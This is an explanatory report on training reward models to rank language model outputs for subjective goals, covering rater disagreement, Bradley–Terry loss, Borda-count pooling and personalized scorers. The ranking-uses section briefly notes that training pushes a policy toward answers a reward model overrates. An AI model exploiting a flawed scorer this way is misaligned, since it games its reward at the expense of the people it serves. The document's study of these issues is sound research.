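# Learned reward models for ranking language model outputs when the target is subjective

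## What a reward model does and why subjective goals call for one

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores a piece of text by how much people would prefer it. To train one, developers have people read two or more answers to the same request and pick the best one, then adjust the model until the picked answers tend to score higher. The model can then rank new answers that nobody has read. Developers of chat assistants use reward models for goals such as being helpful, avoiding harm and writing well, because no program can fully check whether an answer meets them.

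A language model, the kind of system behind a chat assistant, can give many different answers to the same request, so there are answers to rank. It writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, and the model computes the next set of scores from the text including that token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one different draw can change everything that follows. It also shows that a vocabulary of K tokens allows up to K^L different texts of L tokens. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 20 tokens, that is about 9.5 × 10^93. Nearly all of these sequences are nonsense with almost no chance of appearing, but the sensible ones are still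 far too many to list. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that raising a setting called temperature makes the draws more random and lowering it makes them less random. At a very low temperature, the answers are nearly alike, which leaves little to rank.

A candidate is one of the answers a model samples for a prompt, and the policy is the model that writes the candidates. A critic is anything that scores or ranks them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled eight candidates for each of 1,000 prompts from a small open model, at a temperature of 0.8, and used a reward model to select one of the eight. Keeping the highest-scoring of n candidates is called best-of-n.

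### Four kinds of critic

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes three summaries of a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and wants to know what to bring. His own summary mentions three years in a relationship and says he is terrified. A model trained to imitate such summaries wrote that he met the girl a few days ago. A model trained on human comparisons of summaries wrote that the pair will cycle and that he is nervous and excited. All three summaries are short and none is badly wrong, so critics may differ over which is best.

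A lexical metric scores a candidate by counting the words it shares with a reference answer that the developer takes as good. ROUGE is the usual formula for summaries and BLEU for translations. If the man's own summary is the reference, a candidate gets credit for "beach" and "bring", but not for "cycling", which the reference lacks, or for "nervous", although the reference has "terrified". ROUGE takes little compute and anyone can recompute it, but Stiennon and colleagues call it a rough proxy for quality. In their experiments, people preferred summaries optimized for the reward model's score to those optimized for ROUGE.

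Programs and rules can check properties that have a definite answer. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries under 48 tokens, which a one-line program can test. The standard check for computer code is a unit test, a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) says that such checkers give clear, objective results but require a known right answer or a precise specification. All three summaries of the beach post pass the length rule, so the rule cannot rank them.

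A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and a second language model, the judge, decides how far a candidate meets each one. For the summaries, the criteria might be whether the text names the plan for the day and whether it adds anything that is not in the post. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the program as a special case of the rubric, with one criterion, a weight of one, and a verdict of 0 or 1 from an exact match or a test run. Programs and rubrics can also be used together. In mathematics, a check of the final number will pass a solution that reached it through a faulty step, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which rubrics penalize such steps. For both programs and rubrics, the standard must be written down before the critic can apply it.

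Nobody has to write the standard down to train a reward model. The model is a function R_θ(x, y) that takes a prompt x and a candidate y and returns a number. Training adjusts the parameters θ so that preferred answers outscore rejected ones. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, each with a choice by a rater, a person whose comparisons are used for training or testing. From such data a reward model can learn that raters like a summary to mention the cycling, even if nobody listed this as a criterion. It needs no reference answer and can score replies to new prompts, but its score comes without reasons. Generative reward models output a verdict in words instead, sometimes after reasoning, but they also depend on what their training data rewarded.

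### What "subjective" means

Running a unit test settles whether a function passes it, so a target of this kind needs no reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) states that automatic checks are useful only where a verifiable truth exists. Fiction has no such truth, because a writing task, as *StoryAlign* (2026) observes, has no standard solution to compare an attempt with. The kind of target also affects how much training can gain from comparisons. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared models that learned from preferences with models that learned by imitating good examples. Learning from preferences did much better on tasks where answers can have many degrees of quality, such as summarization, but made little difference on tasks with only two outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests.

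The creative writing part of *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) contains 263 pairs of texts, from poems to promotional copy. Both texts in each pair are grammatical, factually accurate and matched in length, so these checkable properties don't distinguish them. Professional evaluators scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance, and a pair was included only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text. People can therefore agree on quality that a grammar or fact checker would miss, but the collection can't be used to estimate how often they do, because it excludes pairs without that agreement.

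The word "subjective" covers three different situations, and a ranker that suits one may be quite wrong for another.

The case for a reward model is strongest when people largely agree but cannot state their standard. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how common this is. They write a preference as P = V + A + T + ε, where V is what programs can check, A is what people can put into words, T is the shared remainder, and ε is noise and personal taste. Their data are 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgements that people had made for their own purposes, such as merging code, giving a paper a prize or voting for a joke. For each of 42 tasks, they trained one predictor on the results of programs, another on programs plus rubric criteria, and a third with access to the text itself. Whatever the third predicts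 beyond the second is agreement that the rubrics missed. Programs and rubrics captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The unexplained part also tended to grow with the number of people judging.

The size of that remainder depends on how thoroughly one looks for criteria, since a better rubric might shrink it. Spangher and colleagues ran four different methods for discovering criteria, then estimated the value of those still missing with capture–recapture, a statistical technique that infers how much remains unseen from how often new finds appear. They still decline to call the gap tacit knowledge in the philosophers' sense. So "cannot state" is best read as "did not manage to state after a thorough search", which is enough to justify using a reward model in practice.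 Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected human feedback to be most worthwhile for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate", and the case for a reward model is strongest for such intuitions.

Raters can also disagree because their tastes or values differ. The sum above combines personal taste and noise in the single term ε, and separating them requires several raters on the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several raters per pair and found that raters diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53, and which is better depends on how much the reader wanted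 to read. Another prompt asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". A third asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one answer objected to the premise while the other complied, so the raters were divided over values as well as style. More raters would not settle any of these disagreements, because they don't come from rating mistakes.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives a toy example of pooling such data. One rater likes iced coffee, the other likes it hot, and the records don't show who made which choice. The pooled choices between an iced cup and a hot one split nearly fifty-fifty, which looks like indifference even though both raters feel strongly. A single reward model that assumes one rater then fits neither of them. Real reward models can also fail in the opposite direction. Zhang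 and colleagues found that standard ones favoured one answer about as decisively when raters were divided as when they agreed.

Raters also make mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random errors tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but shortcuts that many raters share do not. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers with web links that led nowhere. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a regression of overall scores on ten types of error gave refusals the largest weight and factual errors a much smaller one. The raters may have overlooked the falsehoods or forgiven them, but in either case a reward model that learns from such scores will penalize false claims only lightly. In *Fine-Tuning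 Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) produced summarizers that mostly copied whole sentences, and suspected that some raters were using copying as a quick test of accuracy.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, which better procedures can remove. It calls disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience "signal" and says researchers should record and study it. The distinction is sound, but agreement rates alone can't separate the two. Bai and colleagues report that researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time, which could happen with careless raters or with careful raters who had different tastes. Even Ziegler and colleagues, who presumably understood their own task, agreed with one another on only about 60% of choices among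 four texts, where guessing would give 25%. Learning why people disagreed requires reading the disagreements. When Zhang and colleagues did this for two collections, they found errors behind 14% of the cases in one and 24% in the other, while differences over length played a part in 38% and 44%. A single disagreement could have several causes.

### What a ranking is for

Once a critic has ranked the candidates, a developer can show the user the best one. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires extra computation at every request. The developer can also keep only the high-ranking candidates as examples for further training. Or the scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates an answer, the critic scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues organize their survey around these three uses.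 For part of their data collection, Bai and colleagues used a reward model to choose which samples raters saw, most often from sixteen, and they later used reward model scores for reinforcement learning. *GRAM* (2025) likewise lists ranking responses and supplying a training reward as separate applications of one model.

This report is mainly about ranking. It also covers training experiments that test the same reward models, because training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates, which exposes faults that a handful of candidates might never reveal. Results from one setting may not hold in the other. Liu and colleagues report that reward models that score each step of a solution are often better than whole-answer scorers at selecting among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

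### Origins

In the 2000s, web search engines began to train their ranking functions on relevance judgements and users' clicks. Stiennon and colleagues trace their own reward modelling to this field, known as learning to rank. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward of reinforcement learning with one that a model learned from people's comparisons of video clips a second or two long. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people can recognize easily but would struggle to define in a formula. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models in 2019, with raters choosing the best of four texts. A year later Stiennon and colleagues trained a summarizer with 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. People preferred its output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against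 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. In 2021 Askell and colleagues proposed that a chat assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and conceded that all three criteria are "at least somewhat subjective". Bai and colleagues trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness the following year. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had raters rank sampled answers, fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained InstructGPT on its scores. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues said the result fitted the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, and did not present it as a match to human values in general.

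## Deciding what "better" means and whose judgement counts

Before raters compare two answers, the developer has to decide what to ask them. The developer can ask only which answer is more helpful and let the raters decide what "helpful" means, or write guidelines on how to weigh length, accuracy, tone and risk. The reward model learns the raters' own standards in the first case and the developer's in the second, to the extent that the raters understood and followed the guidelines.

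### A short question or detailed guidelines

Askell and colleagues showed people two answers and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. They explained their three criteria, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in a few brief notes. A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for missing details and redirects an ill-informed request, such as a plan to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, and when it claims 80% confidence it is right 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice.

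They also called these criteria "subtle and ambiguous", expected them to conflict, and noted that people and cultures differ over what is harmful. They wrote that whoever deploys an assistant must take responsibility for the definition. They considered honesty the most objective of the three and thought developers might train parts of it without human input, for instance by comparing stated confidence with accuracy. That is a good reason not to ask raters to judge things that can be checked in other ways, especially as raters often miss false claims.

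OpenAI publishes a much longer document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and settles many of the points that a manual for raters must also settle. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the document in October 2026 because models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, causing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, supporting human agency (people's ability to decide things for themselves) and taking care in what the models do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. It kept a firmer default on objectivity. A user can ask for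 a particular perspective, but the model should not guess at one from what the user seems to want to hear. The company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

The two sets of values overlap a good deal, although none of the three 2021 criteria corresponds to human agency. A bigger difference is that the Model Spec includes a chain of command, which resolves many conflicts by ranking instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Askell and colleagues said only that the best behaviour would be a compromise. That gives little help to a rater who has to choose between a more helpful answer and a safer one, and two conscientious raters may well choose differently.

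Adding more broad values to a list still leaves most hard pairs undecided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach much about difficult cases. Obvious examples would be a problem in rater guidelines too. A worked example helps most where raters would otherwise disagree, and a developer can find such cases by giving a trial batch to several raters before writing anything. Mowshowitz also objects to labelling the retired sections "style", since they included "love humanity" and "be curious", which Mowshowitz considers values.

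### How agreement limits a model's score

Raters disagree under any instructions, which limits how well a model can score when tested against their choices. In the 2020 summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with hired raters 77% of the time. A reward model can match raters' choices more often than the raters match one another's if they share a view and depart from it only by mistake.

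Let each rater pick the answer that fits the shared view with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability p², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.27 = 0 and gives p = (1 + √0.46)/2, or about 0.84. A model that knew the shared view perfectly would therefore match a single rater's label 84% of the time, and the remaining 16% would be the rater's mistakes. For an agreement rate a, the general formula is p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. At 63%, the rate that Bai and colleagues reported between researchers and raters, it gives about 75%. Collecting more labels per pair raises the ceiling. If p is 0.84, the majority of three raters is right about 93% of the time, and the majority of five about 97%.

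All of this assumes that every pair is equally hard. If raters instead all agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%, their agreement is again 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%. But a perfect model now also scores only 73%, because it can't predict random choices. Real datasets lie between these extremes. If each label comes from a rater picked at random from a large pool, 73% agreement means the highest accuracy a model can reach on average is between 73% and 84%.

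The formula also assumes that the raters are equally reliable. If one of the two never errs, the other is right 73% of the time, and a perfect model would score 100% against the first rater's labels and 73% against the second's. Mistakes are also not always independent. If two hurried raters both favour the longer answer, they will agree because of its length, and the formula will overstate their accuracy. A model that has learned the same bias will then score higher than a model of careful judgement.

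On subjective tasks, the weakest assumption is that people share a view at all. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but in every pair 84% of people sincerely prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. Two people picked at random will agree 73% of the time, and a model that predicts the majority view will match 84% of individual judgements. These figures would be the same if everyone shared one view and raters made mistakes 16% of the time, but here the other 16% of judgements are sincere preferences that the model gets wrong.

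Agreement between raters was low in both collections that Zhang and colleagues studied. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models against every individual label in MultiPref. A model with 70 billion parameters matched 63.8% of the labels, one with 27 billion matched 65.1%, and one with 8 billion matched 66.3%. If disagreement between raters keeps the highest possible accuracy low, that would explain why the larger models did no better, although the smallest model had the advantage of training on MultiPref itself.

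### Which disagreements guidelines can settle

Zhang and colleagues found several common causes of disagreement besides the mistakes and differences over length described earlier. The table gives their shares, which overlap.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one answer describes itself and the other displays a command prompt |
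| Format | 20% | 32% | A comparison of two styles of hot pot, as a numbered list or under headings |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two recipes in nonsense verse |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Two ways of objecting to a prejudiced question |

These shares are rough. Three of the researchers tested the categories by labelling 50 further disagreements from each collection, and they agreed only moderately with one another, at just under 0.6 on a similar scale.

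Guidelines can settle how to handle unclear requests and how to refuse, because those are matters of policy. Once a developer tells raters to prefer an answer that asks for clarification, a rater who prefers a confident guess is making a mistake. Guidelines can also make raters agree about format and taste, but they don't change what users like. Raters told to prefer numbered lists will favor them whether or not users do. This is acceptable for a company with a house style, but it is a poor way to find out what readers enjoy.

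A critic without guidelines still applies a policy, but one that nobody chose. Zhang and colleagues gave a prompted judge model pairs of answers where raters had split over whether the assistant should comply or refuse. It picked the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On vague requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations at 8.48 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification at 6.94. It would therefore mark down an assistant whose developer wants it to ask first. Trained reward models can be just as decisive without good reason. On pairs that most raters had called a tie, one reward model gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of 76%.

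### What pooling does to a divided group

Suppose that raters compare answers A and B. For 55% of them, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. For the other 45%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. A wins 55% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on the pooled data learns to rank A first. But the mean value of A is 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 and the mean value of B is 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, so ranking by mean value would put B first. The rankings differ because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly.

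*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training, the assistant mentions the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the money.

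Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. Here it is family income. It can also be the rater's identity, the day of the week, or which of two sets of instructions the rater was following. They then proved what the standard training method does with such data. This method, known as Bradley–Terry, fits scores so that a larger gap between two candidates means a higher probability that people choose the higher-scoring one. Let p(a, b) be the share of all raters who choose a over b, and let 𝒜 be the set of candidates. The Borda count of a candidate is its average share of wins:

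BC(a) = (1/|𝒜|) Σ_b p(a, b)

The theorem is that the trained model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b). It assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model is flexible enough to give each candidate any score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly, so the theorem describes only how they tend to rank candidates.

The Borda count is the same as a majority vote when there are two candidates, but it can overrule the majority when there are three or more. With the same groups of 55% and 45%, adding an answer C that everyone considers worse than B can change the winner from A to B. If the larger group ranks the answers A, B, C and the smaller group ranks them B, C, A, then A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 72.5%. So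 B comes first, although a majority still prefers A to B. A reward model's ranking can therefore depend on which other answers the developer showed the raters.

The result can also depend on whether raters are sincere. A's supporters could claim to rank C above B. B would then win only 45% of its comparisons with either rival, C would average 50%, and A would return to first place with 55%. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting. Paid raters with no stake in the result have little reason to try it, but users who know their feedback trains the product might.

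Pooling does not always mislead. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned order matches the order of mean values when the hidden part of each person's valuation has the same distribution for every candidate and varies independently between candidates. Ordinary carelessness roughly meets this condition, but the Pell Grant example does not, because income greatly affects the value of one answer and hardly affects the value of others.

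Where that condition fails, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover mean values from comparisons alone, however many there are. In the example of A and B, if B were worth 1 instead of 10 to its supporters, its mean value would be 0.45 and A should rank first, yet every recorded choice would be the same.

Mean value isn't obviously the right target either. It requires a common scale for comparing one person's 10 with another person's 1, and people can exaggerate. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's valuation of a candidate with its rank among all the candidates, so no preference, however strong, counts for more than a first place. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this disadvantages the low-income students, but also that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking for ratings instead of choices would record some of the missing intensity, if raters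 used the scale in the same way.

### Predicting a spread of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the model predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A wide distribution indicates that people disagree about the answer or that they followed conflicting instructions.

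They tested the idea on the comparisons from Bai and colleagues, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and trained the model without labels for which was which. For the mean-and-variance version, the text of the conversation explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained on the helpfulness half and 77% on the harmlessness half. It explained only 53% when they trained on both, and this drop revealed that the data mixed two criteria.

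A ranker can use the spread by preferring answers whose low-end score is still good. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. For the version with fixed score levels, the figure was 32.1% when the researchers ranked answers by their average score, but 13.4% when they ranked by the first percentile. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, two points below the standard model's.

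Results were less encouraging on data with several raters per pair. Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model using Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, and on MultiPref it picked the preferred answer only 53.3% of the time, against about 66% for standard models. They then changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to account for people giving similar answers similar scores, which raised accuracy to 66.4%. Given one pair that raters disagreed on and one they agreed on, the new model identified the disputed pair 61.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and standard models did slightly worse than that. The new model is accurate enough to choose pairs for people to review, but hardly accurate enough to make decisions automatically.

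Even a perfect distribution could show that students are divided over the Pell Grant answer, but not which students want it. Because the distribution is also learned from comparisons, it cannot reliably show how much the answer matters to them.

### One scorer, one per group or one per person

A single scorer is trained on all the data and requires no information about the user. It is the best choice when people disagree mainly through carelessness, but if they want different things, it gives all of them whichever output would win a vote.

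Training one scorer per group can do better. In the example with A and B, giving each group its favourite yields a mean value of 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.05, more than giving everyone A or everyone B. But each scorer has fewer comparisons to learn from, people within a group still differ, and the system needs data on which group a user belongs to. For the Pell Grant, that means a teenager's family income. Before training separate scorers, a developer can check whether the groups have different standards, for instance by extracting a rubric from each group's choices and comparing the two.

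Another option is to put the relevant facts about the user into the prompt, so that the context is no longer hidden and one scorer could adapt to everybody. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested whether existing reward models can use such facts. Its nine datasets involve writing for a particular person: news headlines, research paper titles and tweets in the person's style, long answers to questions on three broad topics, and explanations of why a product or place on Amazon, Yelp or Google would suit the person. A language model given a profile of the user wrote up to 64 candidates for each prompt, and four general reward models, given the same profile, each selected the candidate they scored highest. The paper measured success by computing ROUGE-L, a form of ROUGE that takes word order into account, against a reference text for that user.

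The general models gained little from the extra candidates. On headlines, all four stayed within 0.005 of the score of a single random sample. On paper titles and tweets, three of the four got worse as the number of candidates grew. The largest losses were 0.038 on titles and 0.025 on tweets, where good scores were around 0.40. On the long answers, no model ended above its starting point. Only the explanations improved somewhat, and the best general model achieved at most 23% of the gain possible with the 64 candidates.

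Ma and colleagues then trained a scorer with 2.8 million parameters that takes the internal activations of the model that wrote the candidates as input. It beat all the general reward models on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048. But the comparison was uneven, because the small scorer had been trained on ROUGE-L scores from each dataset and the general models had not. When the researchers trained one of the large reward models on the same scores, it beat the small scorer on every dataset.

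Little of this may be personal. On the explanation datasets, where users appear more than once, Ma and colleagues also trained scorers with separate settings for each person, then swapped the settings so that each user got someone else's. The swap changed the ROUGE-L score of the selected texts by at most 0.0008. They explain that the candidates were already personal, because the model was given the user's profile when it wrote them, and that the scorer only had to judge which came closest to the user's own writing. But if a stranger's settings work about as well, the scorers must have learned mostly what texts in the dataset have in common. The experiment is much stronger evidence for training a scorer for the task than for training one for each person.

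Overlap with what somebody wrote is evidence of that person's style, but people may prefer a better headline than their own. ROUGE-L also misses paraphrases and barely penalizes a false statement that reuses the reference's words. For the long answers, the original benchmark contained no reference texts, so Ma and colleagues borrowed them from another dataset, which weakens their statement that the users wrote the references in all nine datasets. The possible gain is probably inflated too, because the highest of 64 overlap scores would rise with the number of candidates even if the scores differed only by chance. As a check, Ma and colleagues scored the selections with BLEU, and the small scorer again came first on every dataset. But BLEU also counts shared words, and no users judged the results, so it is still unknown whether people would prefer the texts that these scorers select.

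### Shared standards and personal ones

Some standards should not vary with the user. A false statement about a drug dose is false for everybody, and when an answer could help someone hurt a third person, the third person's interests matter as well as the user's taste. Another risk of personal scorers is that a scorer trained on one person's choices will learn to favour answers that agree with that person. OpenAI's default on objectivity guards against this in its models, and a ranker needs a similar guard. A shared standard is also easier for outsiders to inspect, and it is clear who is responsible for it.

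The case for personal standards is strongest where a choice affects only the reader. Nobody is harmed if one person gets 50 words on gift necklaces and another gets 350, and a single scorer will disappoint one of them for no good reason. A single scorer also raises the question of who has the right to decide. In an earlier explanation, *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI said it wants models to follow instructions even when some people would disagree with the result. It argued that it would otherwise be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A developer who applies one scorer to every matter of taste takes on a smaller version of that role.

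Personal scorers can also be paternalistic. The revised Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility but should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. A scorer that infers tastes from past clicks and silently drops every candidate that doesn't fit them comes close to doing this. Letting users state and change their preferences avoids much of the problem.

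A sensible division is to hold accuracy and harm to others to a shared standard, and to let people set length, format and tone for themselves. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar structure in the Model Spec, where most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Someone still has to judge where the boundary lies, as the dispute over "love humanity" shows. The Pell Grant fits neither category, because it is a matter of content rather than style, but its value depends almost entirely on who is asking.

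Any choice other than a single scorer requires data that many datasets lack. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 at first included only combined labels, and the public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the datasets' creators helped them release the individual judgements. A developer who stores just the winning answer cannot tell afterwards whether a 55% majority came from careless raters or from two groups who wanted different things. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each rater, the strength of each preference and several judgements on at least some of the pairs lets the developer study that question later.

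## Training a scoring model from human comparisons

After deciding what raters should judge, the developer chooses prompts like those the ranker will face and has the policy write two or more answers to each. Raters then compare the answers. The developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its output layer with one that computes a single number, and trains the model on the raters' choices.

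The answers being compared should come from the policy because the ranker will later choose between candidates from that one model. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, point out that such candidates are very similar and therefore harder to rank. A reward model that has only seen pairs of one good and one terrible answer has not been trained to distinguish similar answers. Raters can also rank several answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025), Ouyang and colleagues used every such pair as a comparison when they trained the reward model for InstructGPT.

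As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. The new output layer multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. It usually uses the last token's hidden state, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Since the model processes text from left to right, only that hidden state can reflect the whole answer.

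Developers differ in how much of the model they train. *OR Else* (2026) kept a Llama model with about a billion parameters fixed and trained only about a million added parameters, on 8,000 pairs. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia built its reward model from a 72-billion-parameter language model and got the best results from a single pass through the data. Lambert says one pass is most common because more passes risk overfitting, where the model memorizes individual pairs instead of learning what they have in common.

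### Comparisons or ratings

Developers could instead ask raters to give each answer a mark out of ten and train the model to predict the marks. Most prefer comparisons because people find them easier and make them more reliably. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that comparing answers to the same prompt removes variation due to the prompt's difficulty. Comparisons also remove some differences between raters, since a generous rater who adds two points to every mark would still choose the same answers.

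Raters can also report how strongly they prefer an answer, which simple comparisons don't record. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The raters reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. One pair with a high price contained a full answer about data structures and a reply that was only a spreadsheet error code. A pair with a low price contained two accurate definitions of "nuclear family", one a little more formal.

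Whitfill and Slocum then trained one language model on the choices and another on the prices, without a separate reward model. On new pairs, the two favoured the better answer about equally often (51.1% and 51.6%), but the model trained on prices did better when each pair counted in proportion to its price, by 56.7% to 52.8%, because its mistakes tended to fall on pairs with lower prices. It did worse on pairs that differed only in style, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

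The prices in this study were hypothetical, and people may name different ones when they have to pay. The benefit for ranking is also less direct than for training a policy. Choosing among candidates for one prompt requires only their correct order, but rankers make mistakes, and information about preference strength helps training avoid the most serious ones.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Training requires a formula that connects scores to choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual one in 1952, and chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale. It gives each answer a positive strength s and assumes that the probability of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is its share of their combined strength:

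P(1 beats 2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

A neural network's output can be any number, positive or negative, so reward models use a score r and set s = e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r₁) gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ, the logistic function, turns any gap between scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps give probabilities closer to 100%.

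The next step is to find the scores that best explain the raters' choices. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, and training should make it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the task into minimizing a loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the loss for each pair in this way:

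loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.7685, so the model predicts a 77% chance that a rater will choose A. The loss is −log 0.7685, or about 0.26, if the rater chooses A, and −log 0.2315, or about 1.46, if the rater chooses B. Equal scores would give a loss of log 2, about 0.69, for either choice, so a model whose average loss stays near 0.69 is doing no better than guessing.

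Training then changes both scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option the rater rejected. This is 0.23 if the rater chose A and 0.77 if the rater chose B. The changes are largest for pairs that the model confidently ranks the opposite way from the rater. A mislabelled pair can therefore affect the model more than a correctly labelled one, which is one reason to clean the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that the changes are largest for pairs with similar scores, but this is true only among pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the rater.

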